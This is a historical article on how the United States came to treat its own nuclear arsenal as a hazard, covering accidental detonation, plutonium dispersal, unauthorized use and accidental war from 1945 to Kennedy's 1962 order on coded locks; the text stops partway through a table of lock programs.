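# Nuclear weapons safety and accidental war: how governments came to treat their own arsenals as a hazard

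## How an arsenal endangers its owner

Nuclear weapons safety is the work of keeping a state's own nuclear weapons from exploding, spreading plutonium or starting a war when nobody with authority has decided to use them. This work has been needed for as long as the weapons have existed, because bombers crash, missiles leak fuel, crews make mistakes and warning systems give false alarms. Plummer and Greenwood report in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (1998) that, by the official count, American nuclear weapons were involved in 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused even a partial nuclear explosion. Both were engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which builds the safety devices.

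That record is only partly reassuring. If each of the 32 accidents had carried a one-in-fifty chance of a nuclear explosion, the odds of getting through all of them without one would still have been slightly better than even. The real chances varied a good deal; in the earliest accidents, for example, the nuclear core was not inside the bomb. The count also depends on which incidents are included. In *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, Weaver uses a list that includes lesser incidents and has more than thirty entries for 1951 to 1960 alone.

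### Four hazards

An accidental detonation is an unintended nuclear explosion. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's public handbook on nuclear weapons, sets the threshold at a nuclear energy release greater than that of four pounds of TNT. In Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961), a partly declassified study, engineers identified three possible kinds of cause: equipment that fails by itself; equipment that fails because of fire, shock or stray current; and honest mistakes, such as connecting a cable wrongly or brushing against a switch. They thought the first kind was extremely unlikely compared with the others, but they still worried about "sneak" circuits, in which parts that are each safe alone interact in unforeseen ways. They also noted that it was becoming harder for any single group to understand a whole weapon system, and that human behavior was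 the least understood of the major factors.

An accident can spread plutonium without a nuclear explosion. Burning jet fuel can turn plutonium into fine airborne particles that are dangerous to breathe, and the conventional explosive in a weapon can scatter the metal across the countryside. Two of the 32 accidents spread nuclear material widely, at Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and at Thule, Greenland, in 1968.

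Unauthorized use is deliberate, and the Sandia engineers of 1961 thought it could come from a crew acting on faulty local intelligence, a crew that misjudged a nearby nuclear accident, a saboteur, someone in a psychotic state, or people who seized American weapons stationed with allied forces. A weapon that survives any fire or crash offers little protection against such people, because they want it to work and may know how to make it work.

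An accidental war is one that begins through a false warning, an accident or an unauthorized act rather than a considered decision. In the case of a false warning, every weapon may work as designed and every crew may obey a lawful order from the president, yet the attack they are responding to may not exist. No device inside a warhead can detect that error. The danger is greatest under launch on warning, the practice of firing missiles when sensors report an attack and before any warhead lands, because it leaves only minutes to check the warning. The triggering event does not have to involve a nuclear weapon. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a supersonic missile into Pakistan, and the National Security Archive (2022), a group at George Washington University that obtains and publishes government records, cites the episode as one that could have grown into a wider conflict.

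The four dangers overlap, and the official definition of a nuclear weapon accident covers more than one of them. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) reproduces the definition, whose first item, ahead of nuclear detonation, is an accidental or unauthorized launch that "could create the risk of an outbreak of war." The dangers are treated separately because they call for different remedies. A fire-resistant explosive reduces plutonium dispersal but does nothing about a rogue crew. A coded lock stops the crew, but it does not prevent a launch if a president believes a false warning and releases the code.

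American specialists divide the field differently. William Stevens, who worked on these problems for some thirty years, uses three categories, safety, security and use control, which he abbreviates as S2C in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001). The Department of Defense calls the three together "surety." Safety deals with accidents, security with theft and intrusion, and use control with deliberate firing by the wrong people. None of them covers a lawful order given on false information, which is one reason the engineering literature, though detailed, has little to offer on false warning.

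### What is inside a weapon

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei, in a core of plutonium or enriched uranium. In an implosion weapon, as the Department of Defense's *Glossary* defines it, the core starts out smaller than a critical mass, the least material that can sustain a chain reaction under given conditions. Conventional explosive around the core then compresses it until it becomes supercritical. The chain reaction grows out of control, and the weapon explodes. A thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, uses a fission explosion of this kind to set off a second stage in which light nuclei fuse.

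So the conventional explosive has to go off first, and it has to go off in the right way. That is the job of the electrical system. In outline, the sequence runs like this:

1. The crew sends a signal that they intend to use the weapon.
2. Sensors register the conditions of a real delivery, such as the acceleration of a missile or the changing altitude of a falling bomb.
3. With those conditions met, switches close and let power through. Low-voltage current from a battery becomes high-voltage energy, which a capacitor stores.
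4. At the chosen height or on impact, the fuze triggers the capacitor, which discharges into the detonators. They set off the explosive.

A designer can put a barrier at each step, but an accident can also imitate each step. A bomb that tumbles out of a disintegrating aircraft falls much like one dropped on a target, and Plummer and Greenwood ask how the bomb is supposed to distinguish the two. Many early safety switches ran on small motors that took 28-volt power from the aircraft, and they write that 28 volts can fairly easily reach the terminals of such a switch in a fire.

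The hazard from an accident also depends on how the explosive detonates. A working firing system detonates it at several points at once, but a bullet or fire is more likely to detonate it at only one. If the weapon has one-point safety, a detonation at one point produces essentially no nuclear explosion, though the blast can still scatter plutonium. Early weapons had a simpler protection because crews kept the core in a separate capsule until shortly before use. From the late 1950s, sealed-pit weapons removed that protection because their core was permanently inside the explosive.

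### Always and never

The basic requirement for a nuclear weapon is that it must always detonate on its target when the president orders it, and never at any other time or for any other reason. According to the Department of Defense, insiders call this the always/never rule.

Designers have to limit both how often a weapon fails when someone with authority has ordered its use and how often it detonates when nobody has. Either would be easy alone. Plummer and Greenwood point out that a perfect barrier around the detonators would make a weapon perfectly safe but unusable, because some energy has to get in when the order comes.

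Safeguards that prevent unwanted launches can also make missiles less reliable when the president orders a launch. In a hypothetical arsenal of 1,000 missiles, 50 would fail if the president ordered a launch. Each year there is also a one-in-1,000 chance that a missile will be launched without a valid order, or nearly one in twenty over fifty years. Adding coded locks reduces the yearly chance to one in 10,000, or about one in 200 over fifty years. But a few locks jam and a few crews never receive the code, so 70 missiles would now fail when ordered to launch. Making crews wait ten minutes for a second sensor to confirm an attack has a similar effect. It catches false alarms, but in a real attack it leaves some missiles to be destroyed in their silos.

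Suppose the engineers also replace old wiring. The old wires sometimes break, which disables a missile, and sometimes touch, which sends current where it should not go. Good wiring makes both failures less likely, so the engineers don't have to trade reliability for safety.

On these figures, the lock barely weakens deterrence, since 930 working missiles deter an enemy about as well as 950. But officers had a serious reason to dislike locks, because the average doesn't reflect the risk of many missiles failing together. If the locks depend on a code from somewhere else, a thousand could conceivably fail at once. The Sandia Corporation engineers, who favored coded switches, themselves warned that command control might give an enemy a way to disable a significant part of the force. *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (Elliott, 2005) presents the same problem as a question of who should hold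 the codes. If one headquarters holds them all, its destruction could make the whole stockpile useless, but passing them far down the chain of command raises the chance that one leaks and someone uses it.

A simpler objection to accident protection was that any part that can block an unwanted signal can also, if it breaks, block a wanted one. Weaver recounts that when Sandia engineers pressed for sensing devices on missile warheads in the late 1950s, the Army answered that another switch would hurt reliability. The Army was right that an extra part in the firing path adds a way to fail, but the added risk depends on the engineering and may be very small.

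The 1961 Sandia study addressed this objection. It granted that the easy way to make weapons safer is to give up readiness, but said that careful design could often achieve both, and that a safer weapon might even "make a higher degree of readiness tenable," because commanders could then keep it loaded and close at hand. Later hardware supports the first claim. Sandia developed a second generation of the mechanical switches that keep firing energy away from the detonators mainly to improve safety, but also to raise reliability by using fewer parts. However, the study also noted that weapons on alert spend more time where accidents and unauthorized acts can happen. A government that uses each gain in safety to keep more weapons ready may therefore end up with much the same total risk.

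One of the two errors is also easier to measure than the other. Engineers can test a sample of weapon components to estimate how often they will work, but they cannot do the same for "never." Donnell explains that realistic accident tests destroy expensive hardware, and that no number of tests would be enough because nobody can list every combination of fire, crushing and electrical fault. The Department of Defense therefore treats reliability as a question of what must work and safety as a question of how things fail.

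### Who ran the arsenal

The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency that Congress created in 1946, developed and produced American nuclear weapons until 1975. Its work then passed to the Energy Research and Development Administration and, in 1977, to the Department of Energy, where the National Nuclear Security Administration does it today. The Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico and the Livermore laboratory in California design the nuclear explosive. Sandia, headquartered in Albuquerque, supplies the arming, fuzing, firing and safety systems. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, advise the president and the secretary of defense. Strategic Air Command ran the Air Force's long-range bombers and land-based missiles until 1992. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, drawn from both houses of Congress, oversaw the whole program from 1946 to 1977.

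The armed forces hold a finished weapon for most of its life, while the laboratories that designed it answer to a civilian department. Plummer and Greenwood say the main reason for this arrangement is to give safety the same weight as performance in war. They are Sandia engineers describing Sandia's purpose, so their account is not independent, but the incentives they describe are real. An officer who may have to carry out a strike is held responsible for weapons that fail to detonate, and so has a reason to favor reliability over safety.

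### What the public record leaves out

Most of the evidence about these hazards is American because the United States has published summaries of its accidents, its laboratories have written histories of their own work, Congress has held hearings, and citizens can request documents under the Freedom of Information Act. Publishing accidents makes a country appear to have had more of them, so this evidence doesn't show that American weapons were more dangerous than others.

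Even the American record has large gaps. Information on weapons safety and storage falls into a category called Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name. According to the Department of Defense's *Classification* (2020), it never becomes public automatically, and the Departments of Defense and Energy must jointly decide to release it. Information on how to bypass the locks and fire a weapon without authority is restricted even more tightly. Outsiders therefore know much more about crashes, which leave wreckage and witnesses, than about how hard unauthorized use would be.

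Stevens wanted weapons specialists throughout the government to be able to read his history, so he pared down his first draft and marked it at the lowest level of restriction. The Department of Energy raised it to secret. The National Security Archive requested the history in March 2014 and published a redacted version in November 2022. Much of the section on a 1961 bomber crash in North Carolina is missing. Some of what remains was new even to specialists. Stevens describes a worry at the laboratories, known as POPCORN, that one weapon exploding by accident might set off others stored or carried beside it. Researchers had already discussed that problem for British weapons, but the American debate had stayed largely unknown.

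Secrecy biases the record, and so, less obviously, does its reliance on people from Sandia. Stevens, Weaver, Donnell, Plummer and Greenwood all worked there, and many of the stories about reluctant generals come from the engineers whose proposals the generals resisted. The Archive, which admires Stevens, says a complete history would need more from the military commands, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the headquarters of the civilian agencies.

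Outsiders can say much less about other arsenals. American files offer little help, because the United States also protects what its intelligence services learn about foreign nuclear programs. Even with informed analysis to draw on, specialists who met for the Nautilus Institute's *Synthesis Report–NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* found North Korea's system for commanding its nuclear forces hard to assess. When a government publishes nothing about accidents, locks or false alarms, outsiders can't tell from its silence whether its program has been careful or lucky.

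## 1945 to 1960: complete weapons and the first studies of accidental detonation

### From capsules to sealed pits

For most of its life, an early atomic bomb could not produce a nuclear explosion by accident, because its core stayed in a separate capsule until crews prepared for a strike. A fire or crash could set off the conventional explosive, but there was no core for it to compress. In a summary of weapon accidents, the Department of Defense (1986) explained that a bomb without its capsule contained only natural uranium, so its explosive could not cause a nuclear detonation.

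Stevens, who prepared nuclear warheads as an Army officer in 1952 and 1953, calls this protection absolute, because only a deliberate human act could overcome it. It also made the bombs slow to prepare. On the Mark 4, which entered the stockpile in 1949, a crewman inserted the core in the bomb bay after takeoff, which took about half an hour. Technicians had to charge the batteries, which then lasted less than a month. Commanders accepted this because they expected long warning of an enemy attack. Designers worried instead about duds. With only a few bombs in existence, Los Alamos aimed for fewer than one failure in 50,000 uses. In the early 1950s, as the stockpile grew, a joint committee relaxed the goal to one in 100.

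The capsule became a weaker safeguard even before weapons stopped using it. Some later bombs had a screw-driven mechanism that could insert the capsule, and designers reduced the margin of safety as they kept adding fissile material to raise the yield. Around 1956, Strategic Air Command began keeping fueled bombers on ground alert with capsules already in these mechanisms. The Atomic Energy Commission found out only when heat from the capsules caused reliability problems. According to Stevens, bombs in this state were less safe than the laboratories considered acceptable in peacetime.

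Designers then adopted the sealed pit, mainly because it used scarce fissile material more efficiently. New thermal batteries, inert until an electrical pulse heated them, needed no charging and could be stored indefinitely. Engineers called a weapon with both features a "wooden bomb", since crews could in principle store it with as little care as a piece of wood. The first sealed-pit warhead, the W25 for the Air Force's Genie air-defense missile, went into production in January 1957. A stored weapon now contained everything a nuclear explosion required, so safety meant keeping the chance of an accidental detonation low. For the earliest sealed-pit weapons, the military asked for a chance between one in 20,000 and one in 100,000.

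Sealed pits also meant that any accident that set off the explosive would scatter plutonium. In mid-1958, a joint civilian and military board adopted a limit on how much plutonium could sit in one storage area, which reduced the potential harm from such an accident but not its likelihood. The board's experts assumed that the explosive in every weapon there might go off at once, and they set the limit so that a person 600 meters away would receive no more than about 15 rem.

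### Who held the weapons

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave custody of all nuclear weapons to the civilian Commission, and the armed forces soon sought custody for themselves. The Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) recounts a meeting on the question in New Mexico in May 1948. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, argued that the weapons were too complex for the military to maintain and needed constant inspection by people who could also improve them. The next day General Kenneth Nichols, who headed the joint military organization for nuclear weapons, said that the weapons had to be at hand in an emergency and under a single command. He added that the men who would use them in battle needed practice in assembling and repairing them. The two sides disagreed about readiness and skill, and paid little attention to accidental detonation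 while the capsule guarded against it.

Civilian custody weakened even where it survived. By 1952, Stevens writes, the military commanded the three national storage sites, and the Commission's custodian was a junior civil servant who lived there as a guest. But he still held the capsules, the bombs' nuclear cores, so an officer who wanted to use a bomb on his own authority first had to get its core from him. Only an order from the president to the Commission could release the capsules.

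As the services moved weapons to their own bases at home and abroad, they also took over custody from civilians, and in 1959 the Department of Defense gained full custody of all dispersed weapons. Sealed pits had already weakened the old arrangement, in which civilians could keep the capsule while soldiers kept the rest of the bomb, because a sealed-pit weapon could not be divided that way. Within about three years, the country had lost both the separate capsule, a physical barrier against accidents, and civilian custody, an institutional barrier against unauthorized use.

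### How many accidents could the country tolerate?

In 1955, the Army's Office of Special Weapons Developments made the first attempt to decide what odds of an accidental detonation were acceptable. Its study appears to be unavailable, according to a post for the Federation of American Scientists, but *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons*, a 1957 report by the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, gives its method and figures. The military used "premature" to mean a detonation before the intended moment. The 1957 report came from a military headquarters at Sandia Base, not from the Sandia laboratory, though writers often call it a Sandia report.

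The Army's analysts began with the major American catastrophes of the previous fifty years. For each one they estimated what size of nuclear explosion would have killed as many people or destroyed as much property. They then plotted how often disasters of each size had occurred. Since the nation had survived these disasters, they reasoned, it could survive accidental nuclear explosions at a similar rate. For wartime they accepted roughly the full disaster rate, and for peacetime about a tenth of it. The peacetime limits, with the consequences that follow from them, were these:

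| Yield of the weapon | Accidental detonations accepted per year | Average interval | Chance of none in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10 megatons | 0.00001 | 100,000 years | 99.99% |
| 1 to 10 megatons | 0.00005 | 20,000 years | 99.95% |
| 100 to 1,000 kilotons | 0.0003 | 3,300 years | 99.7% |
| 10 to 100 kilotons | 0.002 | 500 years | 98% |
| 1 to 10 kilotons | 0.008 | 125 years | 92% |
| 0.1 to 1 kiloton | 0.05 | 20 years | 61% |

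To turn a national limit into a requirement for one weapon, the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project used a simple formula. Let A be the accepted number of accidents per year for a class of weapons, L the years a weapon stays in the stockpile, and N the number of weapons in the class. Each weapon may then have a probability of accidental detonation, over its whole life, of

P = A × L / N

The real stockpile figures were secret, but for a hypothetical stockpile of 1,000 weapons of 1 to 10 kilotons and the report's assumed life of ten years, P is 0.008 × 10 / 1,000, or one in 12,500. A larger stockpile requires each weapon to be safer.

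The last column of the table is e raised to the power −10A, the Poisson probability that a rare event won't happen at all. The analysts thought 61 percent too low and tightened the limit for the smallest weapons. They were more lenient with weapons in operational storage, which included bombs loaded on aircraft and missiles on launchers. They applied the full disaster rate to these, reasoning that a country that wants to be able to retaliate must accept some risk. Even after some tightening, they accepted a 78 percent chance of no accidental detonation in ten years among ready weapons of 1 to 10 kilotons, or a 22 percent chance of at least one.

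They knew the method had weaknesses. People see an earthquake as tragic but unavoidable, but they would blame the military and the scientists for a nuclear accident. Political pressure might then curtail weapons programs. An enemy might also exploit the confusion to attack, or officers might mistake the accident for an attack and retaliate, starting an accidental war.

The analysts also thought that existing safety estimates left out the main cause of accidents, human error. Sandia's very small probabilities, which military requirements often repeated, covered only random component failure, the easiest part of the risk to calculate. Relying on what they called educated guesses, the analysts put component failure at about a tenth of the total risk and told designers to aim for a correspondingly lower probability of such failures.

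Decades later, the Stanford electrical engineer Hellman noticed in *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report* that the limits roughly follow a physical rule. The area an explosion destroys grows as the two-thirds power of its yield, so a weapon with a tenth of the yield can explode about 4.6 times as often and cause the same expected damage. The table departs from this rule by up to a factor of about two, which he took as a sign of slightly careless work.

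His more serious objection concerned the top row. He assumed that its limit was meant to allow accidental explosions to kill, on average, as many Americans per year as natural disasters do, about 500. At one explosion per 100,000 years, each would have to kill 50 million people, roughly a third of the population at the time, which he called ridiculous. But the peacetime limits were a tenth of the disaster rate, so the implied toll is nearer 5 million. That is very high for one bomb, but not absurd for a weapon of more than ten megatons exploding near a large city.

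Hellman's complaint about the time span is more convincing. Ten years matched the assumed life of one weapon, but the risk continues as new weapons replace old ones. Over fifty years, the peacetime limit for weapons of 1 to 10 kilotons allows about a one-in-three chance of an accidental detonation. The limits in all the rows add up to about 0.06 accidental nuclear explosions a year, or one every seventeen years, most of them small. That total comes from treating a danger the government had created, and could reduce, as a natural hazard, and nobody is likely to have defended it in public.

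### Inspectors and one-point safety

While the analysts worked on acceptable odds, Donald Quarles, the secretary of the Air Force and a former president of Sandia, worried about actual designs. After visiting the laboratory in early 1957, he prompted a review by a board of military officers under a Navy captain, William Klee. In less than seven weeks the board examined fourteen projects for sealed-pit weapons and made eighteen recommendations, some calling for fundamental changes. Stevens records that people at Sandia accused the board of "nit-picking" and "incredible what-iffing", although the laboratory then spent a year responding seriously.

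Resistance to safety work also came from outside the armed forces. In the mid-1950s a Sandia engineer, Del Olson, reported trouble with a switch that kept a bomb's high-voltage circuit open until the bomb was armed. Sandia's vice president for development made clear that he would rather lose some safety than miss the delivery date. Olson's group fixed the switch in time, so nobody had to choose between the two. The story is fairly credible because its source, Stevens, was loyal to Sandia and had no reason to invent it.

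The nuclear part of the weapon presented a different problem, one-point safety. Designers judged the chance of an accident setting off the explosive at two points at once small enough to ignore, but they could not assume that the nuclear yield from a detonation at one point would stay within the limit of four pounds of TNT. Full-scale tests in 1957 revealed safety problems in the W35, the warhead planned for the country's first long-range ballistic missiles. The program had ended by early 1958, and Los Alamos had to adapt an existing design to replace the warhead.

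Some weapons could pass the one-point test only if inert material was placed inside the hollow pit to prevent a supercritical mass from forming. A mechanism removed the material when the weapon was armed. Sandia Corporation engineers pointed out in 1961 that this created a new way to fail. If the mechanism removed the material too early, a fire that set off the explosive at one point could cause a nuclear explosion, even if the electrical system had stayed safe. If the mechanism never moved, the weapon would be a dud.

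The first such mechanism, made for a Navy warhead, was defective. A physicist at Livermore had designed it in a hurry, and engineers at Sandia's California branch had arranged its production. Stevens does not name the warhead, but his description fits the W47, which armed the Polaris missiles on the Navy's submarines from 1960. The engineers could not get enough power from the Navy for an electric motor, so they used a spring-wound one. They tested the mechanism in ordinary air, but the sealed warhead contained no oxygen, and without it the sliding metal surfaces needed more force than the spring could supply. Routine tests of stockpiled warheads exposed the fault, and the Navy had to accept a costly refit. Stevens writes that the Navy "did not soon forgive the errors". Officers who feared that safety devices would disable their weapons now had a real example, on missiles meant to survive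 an enemy's first strike.

### Sensors and locks

In January 1958 Stevens briefed an Air Force safety group on the warhead that had replaced the W35. The designers considered its electrical system inert because it needed two separate signals that only a missile in flight would supply. The group was not satisfied, noting that anyone who understood the circuits could detonate this warhead, or any other it had examined, with "a handful of equipment, a little time, and the intent." It proposed relying on guards to prevent this.

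Stevens's supervisor, Bob Peurifoy, wanted a barrier inside the warhead instead. He had Stevens add a pair of switches, later known as environmental sensing devices, that closed only under the forces of flight. If a soldier connected the wrong cable on the ground, current could then enter the warhead without arming it. The Army objected that another switch would hurt reliability, because the switches were to close during re-entry, when its arming equipment was performing its most delicate operations. Peurifoy's team turned the switches around so that they closed during launch, which avoided the conflict and still protected the warhead on the ground.

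In 1959 Sandia began extending the idea to all the warheads bound for Europe. Most would use a single switch in which a piston moved through a cylinder as the missile changed speed. Air leaking past the piston controlled its motion, so the manufacturer had to hold the piston's diameter to within twenty millionths of an inch. Willis Whitfield, a Sandia physicist, invented the modern clean room partly to support this work.

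People at Sandia called the devices "goofproofers" because they protected against mistakes by the troops who handled the weapons. The name was unpopular. Stevens heard that someone bluntly told a Sandia manager that the Air Force had no "goof-off" personnel. Several of Sandia's own project groups also resented the devices, partly because they had to explain to their military contacts why a weapon they had called safe needed correcting. The Air Force safety group, however, had endorsed the idea on its merits.

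A sensor of this kind does little against a crew that launches a missile without orders, because the launch produces the forces that the sensor is built to detect. At the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, Iklé (1958) analyzed accidents and deliberate misuse together in *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*. He started with the question of access to the weapons. He later recalled, in remarks that appear in Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion*, that until 1957 the weapons had no safety locks and that a single airman might have charge of one. He added that deterrence cannot prevent an accident "or dissuade a madman."

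Iklé proposed adding more environmental sensors to stop a weapon from firing on the ground, whether through a mistake or crude tampering. To guard against people who could deliver the weapon properly, he proposed a lock inside the warhead itself, so that having the weapon would not be enough to detonate it. Stevens credits the memorandum with helping to establish the formal screening of personnel in sensitive posts, and with possibly the first description of what became the permissive action link, the coded lock that Sandia developed soon afterwards.

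Iklé visited Sandia to look at its hardware while he was writing the memorandum, and Stevens says the finished study drew attention to the risk at a national level and supported the laboratories' work on better devices. In June 1960 a Defense Department directive made safety reviews compulsory for every nuclear weapon system. One of its four standards required "positive measures" against deliberate arming, launching, firing or release without orders, the danger at the center of Iklé's work. The other three covered accidents, inadvertent acts and security.

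### The laboratories' joint report

Quarles, by then deputy secretary of defense, had meanwhile asked the laboratories how future weapons could be made safer. Carl Carlson of Sandia wrote most of the answer, which the three laboratories issued in February 1959 as their first joint safety report. He reviewed past accidents and found that nobody had good data on them or a reliable way to notify Sandia's engineers of new ones. He mainly concluded that changes to the electrical systems of bombs and aircraft offered the best opportunities to improve safety. Livermore preferred mechanical devices inside the pit, the laboratories took about a year to agree on a text, and Carlson resigned in frustration.

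His most practical finding was that the control box on nearly all nuclear-armed aircraft let a crewman arm a bomb with two simple switch movements. If the bomb somehow armed itself, the crewman could not make it safe again without first restoring power to the box. Sandia designed a better box and proposed a second switch elsewhere in the cockpit, which engineers called the war-peace switch, so that two people had to agree to release a bomb. The services at first declined to pay for the new box, but Strategic Air Command's aircraft received it in 1958 and the second switch in 1959, shortly after the command had put its bombers on ground alert.

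All of this work dealt with weapons one at a time. In 1960, after a question from the military, Los Alamos studied what would happen if the explosive in one bomb went off beside other bombs on the same aircraft. It found that certain designs were vulnerable to the POPCORN effect, in which one weapon sets off another. A weapon that is one-point safe on its own can behave differently when a neighboring weapon explodes, because the detonation can no longer be assumed to start at a single, isolated point.

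The concern extended to storage sites because troops in Europe were to destroy their nuclear weapons if an enemy was about to overrun them. They would set off explosive charges fastened to the weapons, deliberately detonating many weapons in one place. When the Army raised the question in 1964, Sandia offered to develop a firing system that would set off the charges at intervals. Nobody accepted the offer, but Sandia built prototypes anyway. Specialists returned to the POPCORN problem in the 1970s.

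### Accidents and decisions

The public heard a calmer account. In February 1958 a New Zealand newspaper, The Press, carried an official American statement on weapon accidents in *Report On Dangers Of Nuclear Weapon Mishap* (1958). The statement said that a fire or explosion might spread nuclear material locally, but that people nearby were unlikely to inhale dangerous amounts. Only a month earlier, the Air Force's safety group had concluded in private that a knowledgeable intruder could detonate any warhead it had examined. The two claims concern different hazards and don't contradict each other, but someone who read only the public statement would not have guessed the private finding. Stevens later objected to official phrases such as "virtually impossible", because the risks could never be zero and nobody could really know them.

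Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, praised Peter Bryant's *Red Alert*, a novel in which an American general maneuvers his country into attacking the Soviet Union. Schelling, an economist at Harvard, considered the book more thoughtful than any nonfiction on how a war might start, and he complained that public discussion had not yet followed events as far as the brink of war. Accidents were easy to imagine, he wrote, but it was harder to trace how they might lead to war. An accident leads to war only if somebody decides to attack, so a government can reduce the danger by changing the conditions under which leaders decide, as well as by preventing accidents.

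He argued that the crucial condition is the advantage of striking first. Suppose, on an invented scale, that a leader loses 40 in a war he starts and 80 in a war that catches him by surprise, because the attack destroys his missiles on the ground. If he waits, his expected loss is 80 multiplied by the probability that the attack is real. Once he thinks that probability is above one half, striking first looks like the cautious choice. If his missiles could survive a surprise attack, reducing his loss in that war to 44, he would need to be about 91 percent sure. The enemy makes a similar calculation, and each side is afraid partly because it knows the other may be about to attack out of fear.

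Schelling drew conclusions from this that many of his readers disliked. Bombers in the air might have more accidents than bombers on the ground, yet still make accidental war less likely, because a country with part of its force safely airborne does not have to act at once. Disarmament might increase the danger if it left each side with a small, vulnerable force. He thought money was better spent on missiles that could survive an attack than on faster warning, which only gives a leader a few minutes to choose between risking a mistaken war and risking the loss of his forces. He also wanted the two governments to prepare ways of reassuring each other after an accident and of standing down together after a crisis, since neither would want to stand down first.

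He recognized that his position had a drawback, since a country that plans to respond slowly and with restraint may look less frightening to an enemy considering a deliberate attack. His argument about airborne bombers also compares two risks without measuring either. More flights mean more crashes, and whether the calmer decisions justify those crashes depends on how often false alarms occur and how well the weapons' safety devices work.

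Critics of deterrence rejected such confidence. In the New Left Review in 1962, Goldstein and Miller argued that deterrence theory depended on nearly perfect control of weapons that were growing more numerous and complex. They argued that no control system could anticipate every form of aberrant behavior, and that faster missiles kept shortening the time for judgment. They thought the risk would rise geometrically with the arsenals but also said that nobody could quantify it, so their forecast has little support.

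Their example was an alarm in November 1961, when a failure in the warning network made it seem for four minutes that the United States might be under attack. Crews rushed loaded bombers onto runways around the world. The commander of Strategic Air Command said afterwards that he had suspected a signal failure and had not alerted the president. He had been able to wait, as Schelling hoped a commander would be, but his only basis for waiting was his own suspicion.

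## From 1959: locks against unauthorized use

### Bombs on allied runways

In early 1960 the United States began deploying nuclear weapons more widely among its NATO allies in Europe. Some of the bombs hung under allied fighter-bombers on quick reaction alert, ready to take off within minutes. American law required Americans to keep custody of the weapons, but the pilots might be German or Turkish.

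Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy inspected American nuclear weapons on allied aircraft in December 1960. By one later account, the only sign of American control at a German airfield was a young sentry with a carbine. Asked what he would do if the pilot tried to leave without orders, he said he would shoot the pilot. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist advising the committee, told him to shoot the bomb instead. According to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, which reprints a National Security Archive collection, the committee questioned whether the United States had legally "lost possession" of the weapons on these aircraft. President Kennedy shared this doubt when he took office. The National Security Archive reports that he and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped further dispersals to allies until plans for locks were under way.

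Agnew already knew of a device that might help. As Stevens tells it, two Sandia engineers, Leon Smith and Don Cotter, had briefed him in 1960 on a problem with demolition charges. Soldiers place these by hand, so the flight sensors that protected missile warheads would not work in them. Don Wilkes, also of Sandia, had therefore invented a switch that closed only when it received a particular series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon, which took the place of the forces of flight. After the trip to Europe, Agnew realized that a switch designed to prevent accidents could also stop someone who wanted to fire the weapon. The switch provided the hardware for a lock inside the warhead, which Iklé had proposed two years earlier.

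Sandia called the lock a Prescribed Action Link, but the armed services insisted on "Permissive" instead of "Prescribed". Stevens considers the change subtle but critical, because civilians and officers were already arguing over who should control the weapons.

### The two-man rule and its limits

During 1961 three high-level committees studied the control of weapons in Europe, and some of this work concluded that better security would be enough without locks. According to OpEdNews, a group under Earl Partridge, a retired Air Force general, found the safeguards for weapons in American hands adequate but recommended steps to prevent the seizure of weapons assigned to allied forces. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told Kennedy that the group had not concentrated on the security of the weapons and that the Defense Department should look into it further.

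The main existing safeguard was the two-man rule, under which nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon. The same principle governs the launch of Minuteman, the Air Force's main land-based missile since the 1960s. Two officers must compare the launch order with a sealed code and agree that it is genuine. The code is in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one. They must then turn two keys at the same time, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both.

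If one officer in 10,000 were willing to launch without orders, and officers were paired at random, both members of a crew would be willing in only one case in 100 million. That calculation assumes that their decisions are independent. But two people in the same bunker may receive the same false report or obey the same rogue superior, and one may persuade or threaten the other. The services also screened people before giving them access to weapons, then monitored them for instability, drug use and heavy drinking. Screening makes an unreliable crew member less likely, but it offers little protection against a stable officer who mistakenly believes that war has begun.

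In their October 1961 study, the Sandia Corporation engineers warned that seals on switches and strict procedures might be less effective against deliberate acts than against mistakes. They recommended that the government seriously consider coded controls for every weapon on ready alert and every weapon deployed with foreign forces. They pointed out that a code could restore the purpose of the two-man rule in a single-seat aircraft, because someone other than the pilot would have to supply it.

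The engineers also wanted to remove some detail from the maintenance manuals. Troops had once needed it to repair weapons in the field, but by 1961 they replaced whole components instead, and the detail could help an unauthorized user. For stronger protection, the engineers sketched a weapon that would resist tampering. Its vital parts would sit inside a protected envelope, and a monitor would detect anyone who broke in and trigger a device that disabled the weapon. A coded switch would let authorized people in. The engineers doubted that anyone could make such a system perfect, but thought it might delay an intruder long enough for others to intervene.

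### Kennedy's order

*National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), which Kennedy signed on June 6, committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands or due to go there, whether American or allied forces would use them. Kennedy attached a memorandum by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who had reviewed what the available equipment could do.

Wiesner saw four possible purposes for a lock, each harder to achieve than the one before:

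1. to stop a single disturbed person;
2. to meet the legal and political requirements of American control;
3. to keep American or allied troops from using weapons without authority in a crisis or a battle;
4. to make a weapon useless to an organized group or foreign power that seized it.

He thought the available locks would probably stop a disturbed person and would deter unauthorized use by troops. They could not fully protect a seized weapon until engineers found a way to make the weapon destroy itself when somebody tampered with the lock. He left the legal question to others.

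He then offered five programs, each covering more weapons than the last:

| Option | Weapons to receive locks | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy; bombs for allied aircraft on quick reaction alert | June 1963 |
| II | All weapons assigned to allied forces, except British delivery systems based in Britain | October 1963 |
| III | All weapons assigned to allied forces, including those British systems | December 1963 |
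| IV | Option III, plus American forces' weapons in NATO, except those based in Britain | March 1964 |
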